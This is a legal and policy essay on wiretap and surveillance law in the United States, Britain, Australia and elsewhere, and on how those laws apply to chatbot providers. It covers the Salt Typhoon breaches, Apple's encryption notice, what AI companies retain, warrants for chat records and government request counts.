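Security specialists had argued since the 1990s that a system built for police taps would also attract intruders. Their strongest evidence came in October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had been inside the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen for months and might have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) quoted specialists who wanted regulators to reconsider CALEA. In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, Schneier thought at first that the attackers might have broken into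 a company that sits between the police and the carriers.

The official findings are more limited than some of the commentary. In November, the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (FBI and CISA, 2024) said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. In December, a senior FBI official said that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment but had not necessarily entered through it. *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that at two of the victims, investigators found the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system.

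CALEA systems were therefore a target, but there is no public evidence that the hackers used them to enter the networks. This is the danger that Denning had taken most seriously in 1993, that an intruder would break into a network by other means and then find the interception equipment. It is less clear what the hackers did once they reached it. Nextgov/FCW later reported that access to interception systems had let them target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. The joint statement listed the compromised communications separately from the copied police information, and did not say that the hackers had used the tapping equipment to listen. Even if they had not, the copied information would be damaging, because a list of wiretap targets can tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has discovered.

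Better security at the carriers would not protect data they have already delivered to the FBI, whose own storage was also breached. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that holds the results of pen register and trap and trace surveillance. Intruders had got in through a third party and exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China.

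The FCC responded to Salt Typhoon with a little-noticed clause of CALEA, Section 105, which stops police from switching on taps by themselves. The section applies to interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises". In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that the section also requires carriers to keep hackers out. A carrier that kept default passwords, did not use multifactor authentication or failed to fix known weaknesses would probably be breaking the law. The FCC reasoned that securing the switch alone was useless if intruders could reach it from an office computer, which fits what investigators had found at the two victims. As Lide put it in *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling*, CALEA had become a "hook" for cybersecurity rules. The FCC also proposed requiring a wider group of companies to write annual security plans.

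The new Republican majority rescinded both by two votes to one on 20 November 2025. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC argued that the ruling had extended a duty about "switching premises" to whole corporate networks. It also argued that the ruling had treated the theft of stored data as interception, a word courts apply only to communications captured in transit. The FCC said it could enforce CALEA only through rules, and it had not adopted any on this point. Its practical reasons were that general security standards were a poor response to a state-backed attack, and that carriers had voluntarily agreed to patch faster, tighten access and share information.

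The textual points are good, especially the one about switching premises. The practical case is less convincing, because the FCC itself noted that Salt Typhoon had exploited publicly known weaknesses, which basic security standards are meant to fix. Carriers' trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez saw the hack as proof that companies have too few incentives to repair their networks. The rescission did not change the 2005 extension, so broadband companies must still be able to tap any customer, but no FCC ruling under CALEA now requires them to take those basic precautions against hackers.

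Congress has not filled the gap. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed a voluntary scheme of best practices with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). In November *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) revealed that a report commissioned by CISA had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in June 2022 and that the agency had withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks. That is doubtful, because although the weakness the report highlighted in the telephone signalling system helped the hackers with early reconnaissance, former officials told Gallagher that it was not how they got in.

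Police and prosecutors answer that weak carrier security is a reason to improve security, not to give up wiretaps. The evidence partly supports them, because the stolen call records were ordinary business data that carriers would have held even without CALEA. They also argue that the market will not protect the public from criminals who use encryption. In 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, called "warrant-proof encryption" a serious problem and said that companies left to themselves would almost certainly not develop "responsible encryption", according to Fox News' *Facebook avoids U.S. government wiretap of encrypted Messenger phone calls*. He meant encryption that the provider can undo when a court orders it.

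But attackers have reason to steal a provider's means of undoing its encryption, and the Salt Typhoon hacks made that objection much harder to answer. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the 2010 plan would have barred companies from offering.

### Why the extension stalled

The FBI needed Congress because CALEA exempts information services, including electronic messaging. The exemption made it hard for the FCC to extend CALEA to messaging apps as it had to broadband in 2005, and the FCC has not formally updated the law's requirements since. But the exemption's existence doesn't explain why Congress kept it, since legislators had extended the assistance duty to email companies in 1986 by changing a few words.

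The exemption also meant that supporters of a messaging mandate had to get a new law through Congress, which usually doesn't act. In 1994 the telephone companies bargained because they feared something worse than CALEA. Online companies in the 2010s were already exempt, so they had no reason to bargain. Industry opposition was powerful mainly because existing law already favored the companies.

Encryption made the government's request more demanding. The plans of 2012 and 2013 could have worked for a service that handled readable messages, because its engineers would only have had to copy them. By 2016 the government was in effect asking companies to remove a security feature for all their customers to carry out a small number of warrants. British ministers can demand such changes and have used that power against Apple, but no American official has an equivalent.

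Security objections mattered from the start. Twenty specialists published a warning against the FBI's plan in May 2013, weeks before the Snowden disclosures. The Salt Typhoon breaches came too late to explain why the early plans failed, but they affect the chances of reviving them. A senator who proposed a new capability mandate today would have to explain why messaging companies would protect their interception systems better than AT&T and Verizon did.

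The availability of other evidence weakened the FBI's case at each critical moment, in San Bernardino, New York and Fresno. Agencies can also break into devices themselves. In 2026 Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked Congress's auditors to review how federal police hack Americans' devices, according to Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans*. Hacking is dangerous because agencies that rely on software flaws have a reason to leave them unrepaired. It is also slow and works on one target at a time, so the FBI has never accepted it as a full substitute for a mandate.

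The exemption and encryption together probably did the most to stop the extension. The exemption kept the companies outside the mandate unless Congress acted, and encryption meant that any bill strong enough to satisfy the FBI would also break a product that millions of people used.

The proposal before Congress at the start of December 2026, the STOP CSAM Act, would let victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that host or help to spread images of it. Senator Josh Hawley announced in July that the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Congress was likely to vote on that bill in the second week of December, though the final text might leave the Act out. Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the Act threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. It would not require companies to build a way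 to intercept messages, but a company that fears lawsuits over messages it cannot read might stop encrypting them.

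## Broad British and Australian powers over messaging and cloud services, 2000 to 2026

British surveillance law covers any company that gives people the use of a telecommunication system, a definition Parliament worded to include services not yet invented. It has no exemption like the one that kept American messaging companies outside CALEA. But the law's heaviest duties, building a tap and retaining records, apply to a British company only after a minister gives it a notice.

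### How the British definition grew

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defined a telecommunications service as one that gave people access to, and facilities for using, a system that exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy. The company did not have to own the system. This definition covered telephone companies and internet providers, and arguably webmail companies. The Act let ministers order companies serving the public to maintain an interception capability. A 2002 order exempted companies with 10,000 customers or fewer and those whose telecommunications service was only part of a financial business.

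In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive, which put the British rules based on it in doubt. That July, Parliament took less than a week to pass an emergency law replacing them, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act. One clause, which had little to do with the ruling, extended "telecommunications service" to any service that consists in or includes "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" that people transmit, or may transmit, over a telecommunication system.

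Ministers called this a clarification, but a group of law academics called the Act a serious expansion of state surveillance. The ministers' argument was fair for webmail, which people use to send messages. The clause was a bigger change for storage companies, since a business that keeps a customer's files may have no part in sending them to anyone.

The emergency law expired at the end of 2016, but the *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016) kept its wording. The Act defines a communication to include "data of any description" and signals "between a person and a thing". The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) describes the definitions as "intentionally broad" so that they stay relevant to new technologies, and it lists web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services as covered. The argument that kept Gmail outside the EU's old definition would have failed under the British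 Act.

In 2024, Parliament widened the definition again to include a company that controls a system entirely outside the United Kingdom if another company uses that system to serve people in Britain. The change prevents a group from escaping the Act by putting its servers in one company and its British customers in another. The trade body techUK objected in *The Investigatory Powers Amendment Bill* that the wider reach abroad would conflict with other countries' laws and make Britain less attractive to investors.

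### Notices and who approves them

The Secretary of State, in practice usually the Home Secretary, can give a company three main types of notice.

| | Retention notice | Technical capability notice | Notification notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Keep specified metadata | Build or maintain the ability to help with warrants and data requests | Warn the government before making specified product changes |
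| Who can receive it | Telecommunications and postal operators | The same companies, and anyone planning to become one | Those of these companies that have already helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice |
| Approval by a Judicial Commissioner | Required | Required | Not required |
| Time limit | 12 months' storage at most | Two years, renewable | None set in the Act |

A retention notice can cover the sender and recipient of a communication, its time, type and location, and the internet services a customer connected to, but not the content of communications. The company may have to generate records it would not otherwise have kept. Under the code, ministers consider how many customers the company has, how fast it is growing and how many data requests it receives. They must also consider limiting the notice to particular places or groups of customers. A notice can still cover all of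 a company's customers. How close Britain comes to the general retention that the EU's Court of Justice condemned in 2016 therefore depends on the notices, which the public cannot read.

A technical capability notice imposes the heavier duty. The minister must consider it necessary and proportionate after weighing its likely benefits against the number of users affected, its technical feasibility, its cost and its other effects on the company. The minister must also consider privacy and the security of telecommunication systems, and must consult the company first. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's conclusions on the principles that courts apply to government decisions. The Commissioner therefore asks whether the minister could properly have reached those conclusions, though the Act also requires the Commissioner to take enough care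 to protect privacy.

A notice can require a company to keep the ability to remove encryption only if the company or its contractor applied the encryption and removing it is reasonably practicable. Police still need a warrant to read a message, because the notice does not authorise anyone to do so. The company must obey the notice and must not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission. The government must contribute to the cost.

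A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister, who must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act* as amended in 2024, the company does not have to comply with the disputed part during the review, but it must not change its service in a way that would reduce its ability to help investigators. A company planning to introduce stronger encryption could therefore have to wait until the review ends.

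The notification notice, also new in 2024, gives ministers time to react before a product changes. The government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* describes the notice's targets as companies that provide, or may be expected to provide, access "of significant operational value". The notice does not let ministers veto a change, but a minister who learns of a plan early can give the company a technical capability notice before the feature reaches customers, which comes close to a veto in practice.

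Notices can go to companies abroad, and British courts can enforce them against those companies if they concern interception or metadata, but not if they concern hacking into equipment. The Act leaves open what happens if a company's home government objects, a question the Apple case soon raised.

### The Apple notice

By default, Apple holds the encryption keys to the backups and photos that customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, so it can give police a readable copy in response to a warrant. If a customer turns on an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, only the customer's own devices hold those keys.

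The Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports from court documents that the notice covered several categories of iCloud data from customers worldwide, and required Apple to remove encryption where reasonably practicable. The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain*.

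Apple said the withdrawal affected ten types of data, including backups, photos and notes. Another 15 types, such as passwords and health records, remained end-to-end encrypted, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Apple could not turn the feature off remotely for British customers who already used it, so it said it would give them time to do so themselves. Apple had not set a deadline by November 2026.

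Withdrawing the feature left Apple able to read new British customers' data, as the government wanted, but it could not satisfy a notice that applied worldwide. Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers. The Home Office wanted the existence of the case kept secret, but on 7 April 2025 the tribunal refused and named the parties and the power in dispute. The civil liberties groups Privacy International and Liberty, together with two individuals, had filed a separate claim in March.

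The government's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice, which made a public trial difficult. In July 2025 the tribunal told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Lawyers could then argue in public about a hypothetical notice without anyone confirming the real one. The tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to join the case.

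Meanwhile the American government was pressing Britain to withdraw the demand, which President Trump compared to "something that you hear about with China". On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users only. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that "British users" could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances".

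No court had ruled that the first notice went too far. The reports suggest that diplomacy narrowed it, but that protection depends on the company's home country being powerful and willing to object. After the dismissal, Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer quoted by Computer Weekly, thought Apple and the government might have reached an arrangement. Any such arrangement did not last, because Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

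On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had divided the September hearing into three parts. Everyone could attend the first, the campaign groups were excluded from the second, and both they and Apple were excluded from the third. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal presented the arguments of those excluded. The judges also issued two judgments that they cannot publish.

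The government argued that confirming the notice would harm national security. The tribunal inferred that officials had authorised briefings to newspapers, and the government had allowed Apple to brief American officials. By then anyone with a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice, according to Crane's (2026) summary, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*. This reasoning helps Apple more than it would help a smaller company, whose notice might never leak. The tribunal would then have no newspaper reports from which to conclude that the secret was already out.

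The tribunal did accept that publishing the notice's content and all the evidence would be harmful, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from a community news site. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act cannot be used to regulate the security and privacy features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires.

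A government spokesperson replied that Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). That is accurate for standard iCloud accounts, because Apple has always held the keys to them. Apple has no such ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, so it would have to redesign the feature or stop offering it. CALEA bars American police from prohibiting a feature, but if the tribunal accepts the government's reading, a British minister will in effect be able to prohibit one by requiring an ability that the feature would remove.

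### Australia's narrow retention law and wide assistance law

Australia passed a retention mandate in 2015 and an assistance law in 2018, and defined the companies they cover in opposite ways.

Australia's 2015 law requires telephone companies and internet providers to keep metadata for two years, including the subscriber's identity and the source, destination, time, duration and equipment location of each communication. It covers services run by a carrier or internet provider that has communications infrastructure in Australia. Companies do not have to keep the content of communications, the websites a customer visits, or records of messaging services that other companies run over the connection. A mobile company therefore has to keep details of a customer's text messages but not of the customer's WhatsApp messages.

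The responsible minister can extend the duty to another type of service by declaration, but the declaration lapses after 40 parliamentary sitting days, so parliament must vote to make the extension last. Investigators need a warrant for the retained data only if they are trying to identify a journalist's source. In the late 2010s agencies authorised around 300,000 disclosures of metadata a year, including simple checks on who owned a telephone number.

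The Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, applies to "designated communications providers". Its list has 15 categories. They include carriers, equipment makers, software developers and anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. This wording may be wider than Britain's, because a company need not help anyone communicate. The Act created three grades of demand:

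| Demand | Who makes it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Heads of police and intelligence agencies | Helps if it chooses to |
| Technical assistance notice | Head of the security service ASIO, or of a police or anti-corruption agency with interception powers | Must help with abilities it already has |
| Technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's agreement | Must build a new ability |

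None of these demands needs a judge's approval, although police still need a warrant wherever the law already required one. A demand must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. A company facing a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's national security laws, recommended that an independent tribunal approve the compulsory notices.

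The Act's main limit is that no demand may require a company to build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, into its encryption or other protections. The definition excludes weaknesses that the company introduces selectively into a device or account connected with a particular person. Technology companies complained that it was unclear how large a "class" was. Software that unlocks one suspect's phone would probably work on every phone of that model, which is why Apple refused to write it for the FBI in 2016. The Act partly addresses this by also forbidding anything that creates a material risk of unauthorised people reaching other users' secure information.

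The Act is clearer that a capability notice cannot require a company to build a new means of decryption. A notice also cannot require a telecommunications service to acquire an interception capability or retain metadata, because other laws govern those duties. Under the Act's wording, an Australian minister could not lawfully give Apple the notice that Britain apparently gave it.

Australian agencies used the powers sparingly at first. Police made seven requests in the financial year 2018–19 and 11 in 2019–20, all for voluntary help. ASIO said in 2020 that it had used the Act fewer than 20 times. Agencies may have seldom needed the powers, or companies may have cooperated because they knew a compulsory notice could follow. In 2024 the head of ASIO, Mike Burgess, said he expected to use the compulsory powers soon, so voluntary cooperation evidently had limits.

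### Message tracing in India and user thresholds in Switzerland

Since 2021, India has required any messaging service with more than five million registered users there to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or authorised official orders it. The order must concern a serious matter such as national security, public order or sexual violence. The service need not reveal the contents of any message. But to trace a message that thousands of people have forwarded, it would need some record connecting every copy to its source, and it cannot know in advance which message police will ask about. WhatsApp challenged the rule in 2021 and told the Delhi High Court in 2024 that it would leave India rather than break its encryption.

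The Indian rule fits chatbots badly because it applies to services that are primarily for messaging, and because a question to a chatbot has an obvious originator, the account holder who typed it.

In January 2025 Switzerland proposed to set providers' duties by their size. The draft ordinance would have required online communication services with as few as 5,000 users to identify their users and keep the identifying records for months. The largest services would have had duties close to those of telephone companies. Providers would have had to remove encryption they had applied themselves, though not end-to-end encryption between users. The proposal drew heavy criticism, including from Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email. In July 2025 Proton launched a chatbot called Lumo and said Lumo would be its first product to move out of Switzerland because of the plan. Moving a chatbot's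 servers is easier than moving a telephone network, but it would not exempt a company from the British Act, which covers any company that serves people in Britain.

### Whether the definitions cover a chatbot company

The British definition, unlike the one in EU telecoms law, does not require a person at the other end of the exchange.

| Element of the British definition | Ordinary chatbot | Is it met? |
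|---|---|---|
| A communication, including signals between a person and a thing | The user's question and the chatbot's answer | Yes |
| A system for transmitting communications | The internet | Yes |
| A service that gives access to the system, or helps to create, manage or store communications | The company saves the conversation and can draft emails for the user | Probably |
| An offer to people in the United Kingdom | British users can open an account | Yes |

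The dispute would be over the third element. When the drug suspect asks a chatbot about customs checks, the question travels over the internet and the company stores it, so the company seems to be storing a transmitted communication. The best counterargument is that this reading would make every online shop a telecommunications operator, since they all store what customers type, and Parliament can hardly have meant that. The Home Office code gives this argument some support, since it treats websites and apps as operators "only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service".

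But an example in the code undermines the argument. When a customer hires a car through an online form, the code treats the hire company as providing the telecommunications service used to make the booking. If a booking form is enough, a chatbot that stores months of conversation more clearly qualifies. The code is only the government's interpretation, which courts may consider but don't have to follow. No published judgment appears to have settled whether a chatbot company is an operator.

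If the company is covered, a retention notice could make it keep account details, internet addresses and times of use for up to 12 months. The definition of this data includes the recipient of a communication "whether or not a person", so the recipient can be a machine. The notice could not make the company keep users' questions, because they are content.

A technical capability notice could help police get the questions themselves by requiring the company to be able to copy a suspect's chats for investigators with an interception warrant. British law treats copying a message stored in a telecommunication system as interception, so the warrant could cover saved conversations as well as new ones. Most AI providers could not raise Apple's main objection, because they process questions in readable form and would not have to weaken any encryption. A provider that redesigned its service so that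 its own staff could not read conversations would be much closer to Apple's position. If it had previously helped with a warrant, a notification notice could also require it to warn the government of the redesign.

Other AI businesses are harder to classify. A company that supplies a model to another firm's app may never deal with the app's users. The 2024 amendment could cover the supplier if its servers count as a telecommunication system, but they mainly compute answers rather than transmit messages. If a model runs entirely on the user's own computer, there is no service to which a notice could apply. Capability notices probably could not cover a bank's customer-service chatbot, because the *Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations* (2018) exclude companies whose telecommunications service is only part of their financial business.

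Australian laws differ in whether they reach chatbot companies. The 2015 data retention mandate does not, because these companies are not carriers or internet providers. A minister could try to add chatbots by temporary declaration, but the law covers only services that carry communications or enable others to carry them, and only companies with communications infrastructure in Australia. An overseas chatbot company could argue that it meets neither condition.

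Australia's 2018 Act almost certainly applies to chatbot companies, because a chatbot is an electronic service and one Australian user is enough. Police with a warrant could therefore require such a company to use its existing systems to copy a suspect's new questions. The Act also covers software developers, so even the maker of a model that people download and run at home could receive a demand.

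It is less certain whether the Attorney-General could order the company to build a system for copying questions if it had none. Capability notices cannot require suppliers of a "telecommunications service" to create interception capabilities, but Australian law ties that term to carrying communications, so a chatbot company might lack this protection, which telephone companies have. The government could argue that a tool for copying one account's questions creates no systemic weakness, because it leaves the encryption between the user and the company intact. The company would reply that an intruder could use the tool on any account once it existed.

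## What police can already obtain from AI providers, 2023 to 2026

Police can read most chatbot conversations under existing law. AI providers store them and must hand over a suspect's data when police serve a valid warrant. The data police can get depends mainly on what each company keeps and for how long.

### What the companies store

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and OpenAI erases it from its systems within 30 days unless it has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. A "temporary chat" does not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Deleting a conversation does not delete uploaded files that the user saved to the file library, such as a photograph of a shipping label.

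Anthropic, which makes Claude, also erases deleted conversations within 30 days, but *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for some data. If users let the company train models on their chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage rules, it keeps the user's prompts and Claude's answers for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Police are more likely to want flagged chats than ordinary ones, so Anthropic may hold some of the most useful evidence well beyond 30 days.

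Providers also hold account data, such as names, email addresses, session times and IP addresses. Many chatbots have a memory that carries facts about the user between conversations. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that memory turns a transcript into a long-term profile, and that a chatbot that acts for its user leaves a record of real-world actions. Police can therefore learn much more from one warrant than the contents of one conversation.

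### One question in three settings

The drug suspect's question about customs checks leaves different traces depending on where the suspect types it.

If the suspect has an ordinary ChatGPT account, OpenAI holds the question, the answer and the account details. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires American police to get a warrant for the conversation, but only a subpoena for the account details. If police ask OpenAI to preserve the data while they apply for a warrant, the suspect can no longer erase it by deleting the chat. But if the suspect deleted the chat six weeks before police asked, OpenAI has probably erased it.

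Now suppose the suspect works for a freight company and types the question into an assistant that the company built on OpenAI's model. The assistant sends the question to OpenAI through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software connect to the model. OpenAI lets approved API customers choose "zero data retention". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI then keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. If the freight company has chosen this option, a warrant served on OpenAI would produce the company's account records but not the question. Police would have to go to the freight company, which may have logged everything its employees typed. Without a special agreement, the provider usually keeps its own record for a short time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*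 gives 30 days as the normal limit for API traffic.

Zero retention is a commercial promise that a provider can withdraw. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no zero-retention option. In August it let eligible business customers use Fable 5 with zero retention again until a new scheme began, under which customers would keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies. Police could still find the records, but they would have to ask the customer. The same month, OpenAI wrote that some serious risks become visible only across several requests, and it previewed a system for detecting them while keeping zero retention. Safety monitoring thus gives providers a reason to keep records that their business customers don't want them to have.

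In the third setting, the suspect downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on a laptop. No AI provider receives the question, so police cannot use a warrant to get it from one. They can read it only if the program saved a copy and they can get into the laptop.

Police often search the user's device even when a provider has the chat. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that most people consent when officers ask to search their phones, TechSpot reported. Ryan Schaefer, a student accused of damaging 17 cars in a Missouri State University car park, agreed to a search, and officers found ChatGPT messages he had sent shortly after the alleged vandalism.

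### Why police lack records more often than access

Because a model normally works on readable text, an ordinary AI provider is technically able to read whatever its users type.

Confidential computing could change this. It runs the model inside a sealed part of the hardware whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The user's device checks a cryptographic certificate showing which software is running there, then encrypts the question so that only the sealed part can open it. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that works this way for conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Christakis calls it the first mass-market example. A warrant served on Meta would not give police a readable copy of a conversation held in that mode.

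This protection lasts only as long as the software stays the same. The provider writes that software, so a government could try to make the provider produce a version that copies the question, much as the FBI asked Apple to weaken an iPhone's protections in 2016. Christakis also points out that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm.

Most chatbots do not work this way, so police face a different obstacle from the one behind the FBI's "going dark" campaign. When they cannot get a question a suspect asked a chatbot, it is usually because nobody kept a copy.

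### Whether American law protects prompts

The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, sets the American rules for stored data. It protects the "contents" of communications only if the company holding them provides an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. Congress wrote these categories decades before today's chatbots, so lawyers have to argue that a chatbot fits them.

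The main argument, which Pfefferkorn makes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, compares chatbots with websites. A browser sends data to a computer, which sends data back without any human taking part. American courts have treated these exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. They have also counted search terms and entries in online forms as contents. A question to a chatbot is likewise text that a user sends to a company's computer, and Pfefferkorn argues that the answer is contents too. The surveillance specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history. They argue that a communication does not need a second person to receive it, whereas EU telecoms law requires an exchange between persons.

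The Act's wording supports this argument only in part. Its rule on remote computing services covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, which describes a chatbot's answer well. But the rule applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer, and has no authority to use it for other services. A company that trains new models on its users' chats arguably fails that condition. It might still count as an electronic communication service, but the warrant rule would then apply only if a saved chat is in "electronic storage", a term that courts have interpreted in different ways.

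Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a 2026 conference panel agreed many chatbots probably fall under both categories. The panellists conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated. No reported decision had squarely settled the point when Colorado Lawyer published *From Prompt to Production* in spring 2026.

If the Act did not cover AI providers, users would lose its warrant rule and have to rely on the Constitution, and police would lose their statutory power to make a provider preserve data. Courts may also have to decide who counts as the addressee of a prompt. The Act generally stops a provider from voluntarily giving police the contents of communications, but it lets an addressee consent to disclosure. If a court held that the AI provider was the addressee, the provider could give police a user's chats without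 a warrant. Salgado and Pell's reading would help avoid this result, because under it a prompt needs no addressee.

### The first warrants

Federal agents have so far acted as if they need a warrant for chats. Homeland Security Investigations obtained the first known federal warrant to OpenAI while investigating child exploitation. Agents knew the suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about ChatGPT exchanges unrelated to the investigation. These included a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, along with ChatGPT's answer.

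In September 2025 prosecutors obtained a warrant that used those exchanges to identify the account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The warrant described the user as the person who had typed the Sherlock Holmes question "on about April 18, 2025" and required OpenAI to disclose the user's name, account credentials, session history and internet addresses for that month.

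The agent's sworn statement cited the parts of the Stored Communications Act on contents held by both types of provider. Pfefferkorn reads this as a sign that the government thinks the Act covers AI companies, though she acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant template. Her second piece of evidence is a warrant the FBI used to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. That warrant is sealed, so the public cannot tell which law it cited.

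Company policies are another reason for agents to get warrants. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police the content of chats. xAI's policy is less clear, because it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant."

Defendants have had little success in blocking these demands. In June 2026 a man named Kim, facing securities fraud charges in New York, asked a judge to quash a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that they would reveal his communications with his lawyer. Judge Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled (Inner City Press, 2026). *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that she then let the warrant stand and did not decide whether the chats were privileged, so Kim could still claim privilege over particular items later.

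Judge Rakoff, also in Manhattan, had already rejected such a claim in February, in the case of Bradley Heppner, a company executive. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he held that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's chats with Claude because they were not confidential. The separate protection for legal preparation did not apply either, because Heppner had not used Claude at a lawyer's direction. Christakis notes that the ruling in another case, Warner, conflicts with Rakoff's on this second protection.

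### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests twice a year. The numbers are small but have grown quickly.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
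| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content and for account data both rose about elevenfold in 18 months. The latest figures, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, are still very small for a company whose weekly users, by Pfefferkorn's estimate, exceed a tenth of the world's population. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI supplied data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts. Most requests therefore seem to concern one or two people.

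Anthropic also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in the second half of 2025, while governments demanded content from eight accounts. Police may therefore be asking for many chats to be preserved that they never obtain. Intelligence demands are reported separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which for Anthropic was 0 to 99 in 2024.

These counts understate how often police read chatbot conversations, because they leave out searches of phones and laptops. Each warrant also counts once, whether it covers a single account or everyone who typed a particular phrase.

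### Searching for everyone who typed a prompt

Police usually start with a suspect and get a warrant for that person's data. With a reverse warrant, they start with a place, a search term or a prompt and ask a company to identify the users who match. The Congressional Research Service treats the Sherlock Holmes warrant as probably the first reverse warrant for chatbot data. Suarez and Mieczkowski count it as a targeted warrant, because agents were looking for one person they already suspected. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the technique OpenAI would have had to use would also work for a much wider search. If OpenAI can find the account that asked about Sherlock Holmes, it can probably list every account that asked how to build a pipe bomb.

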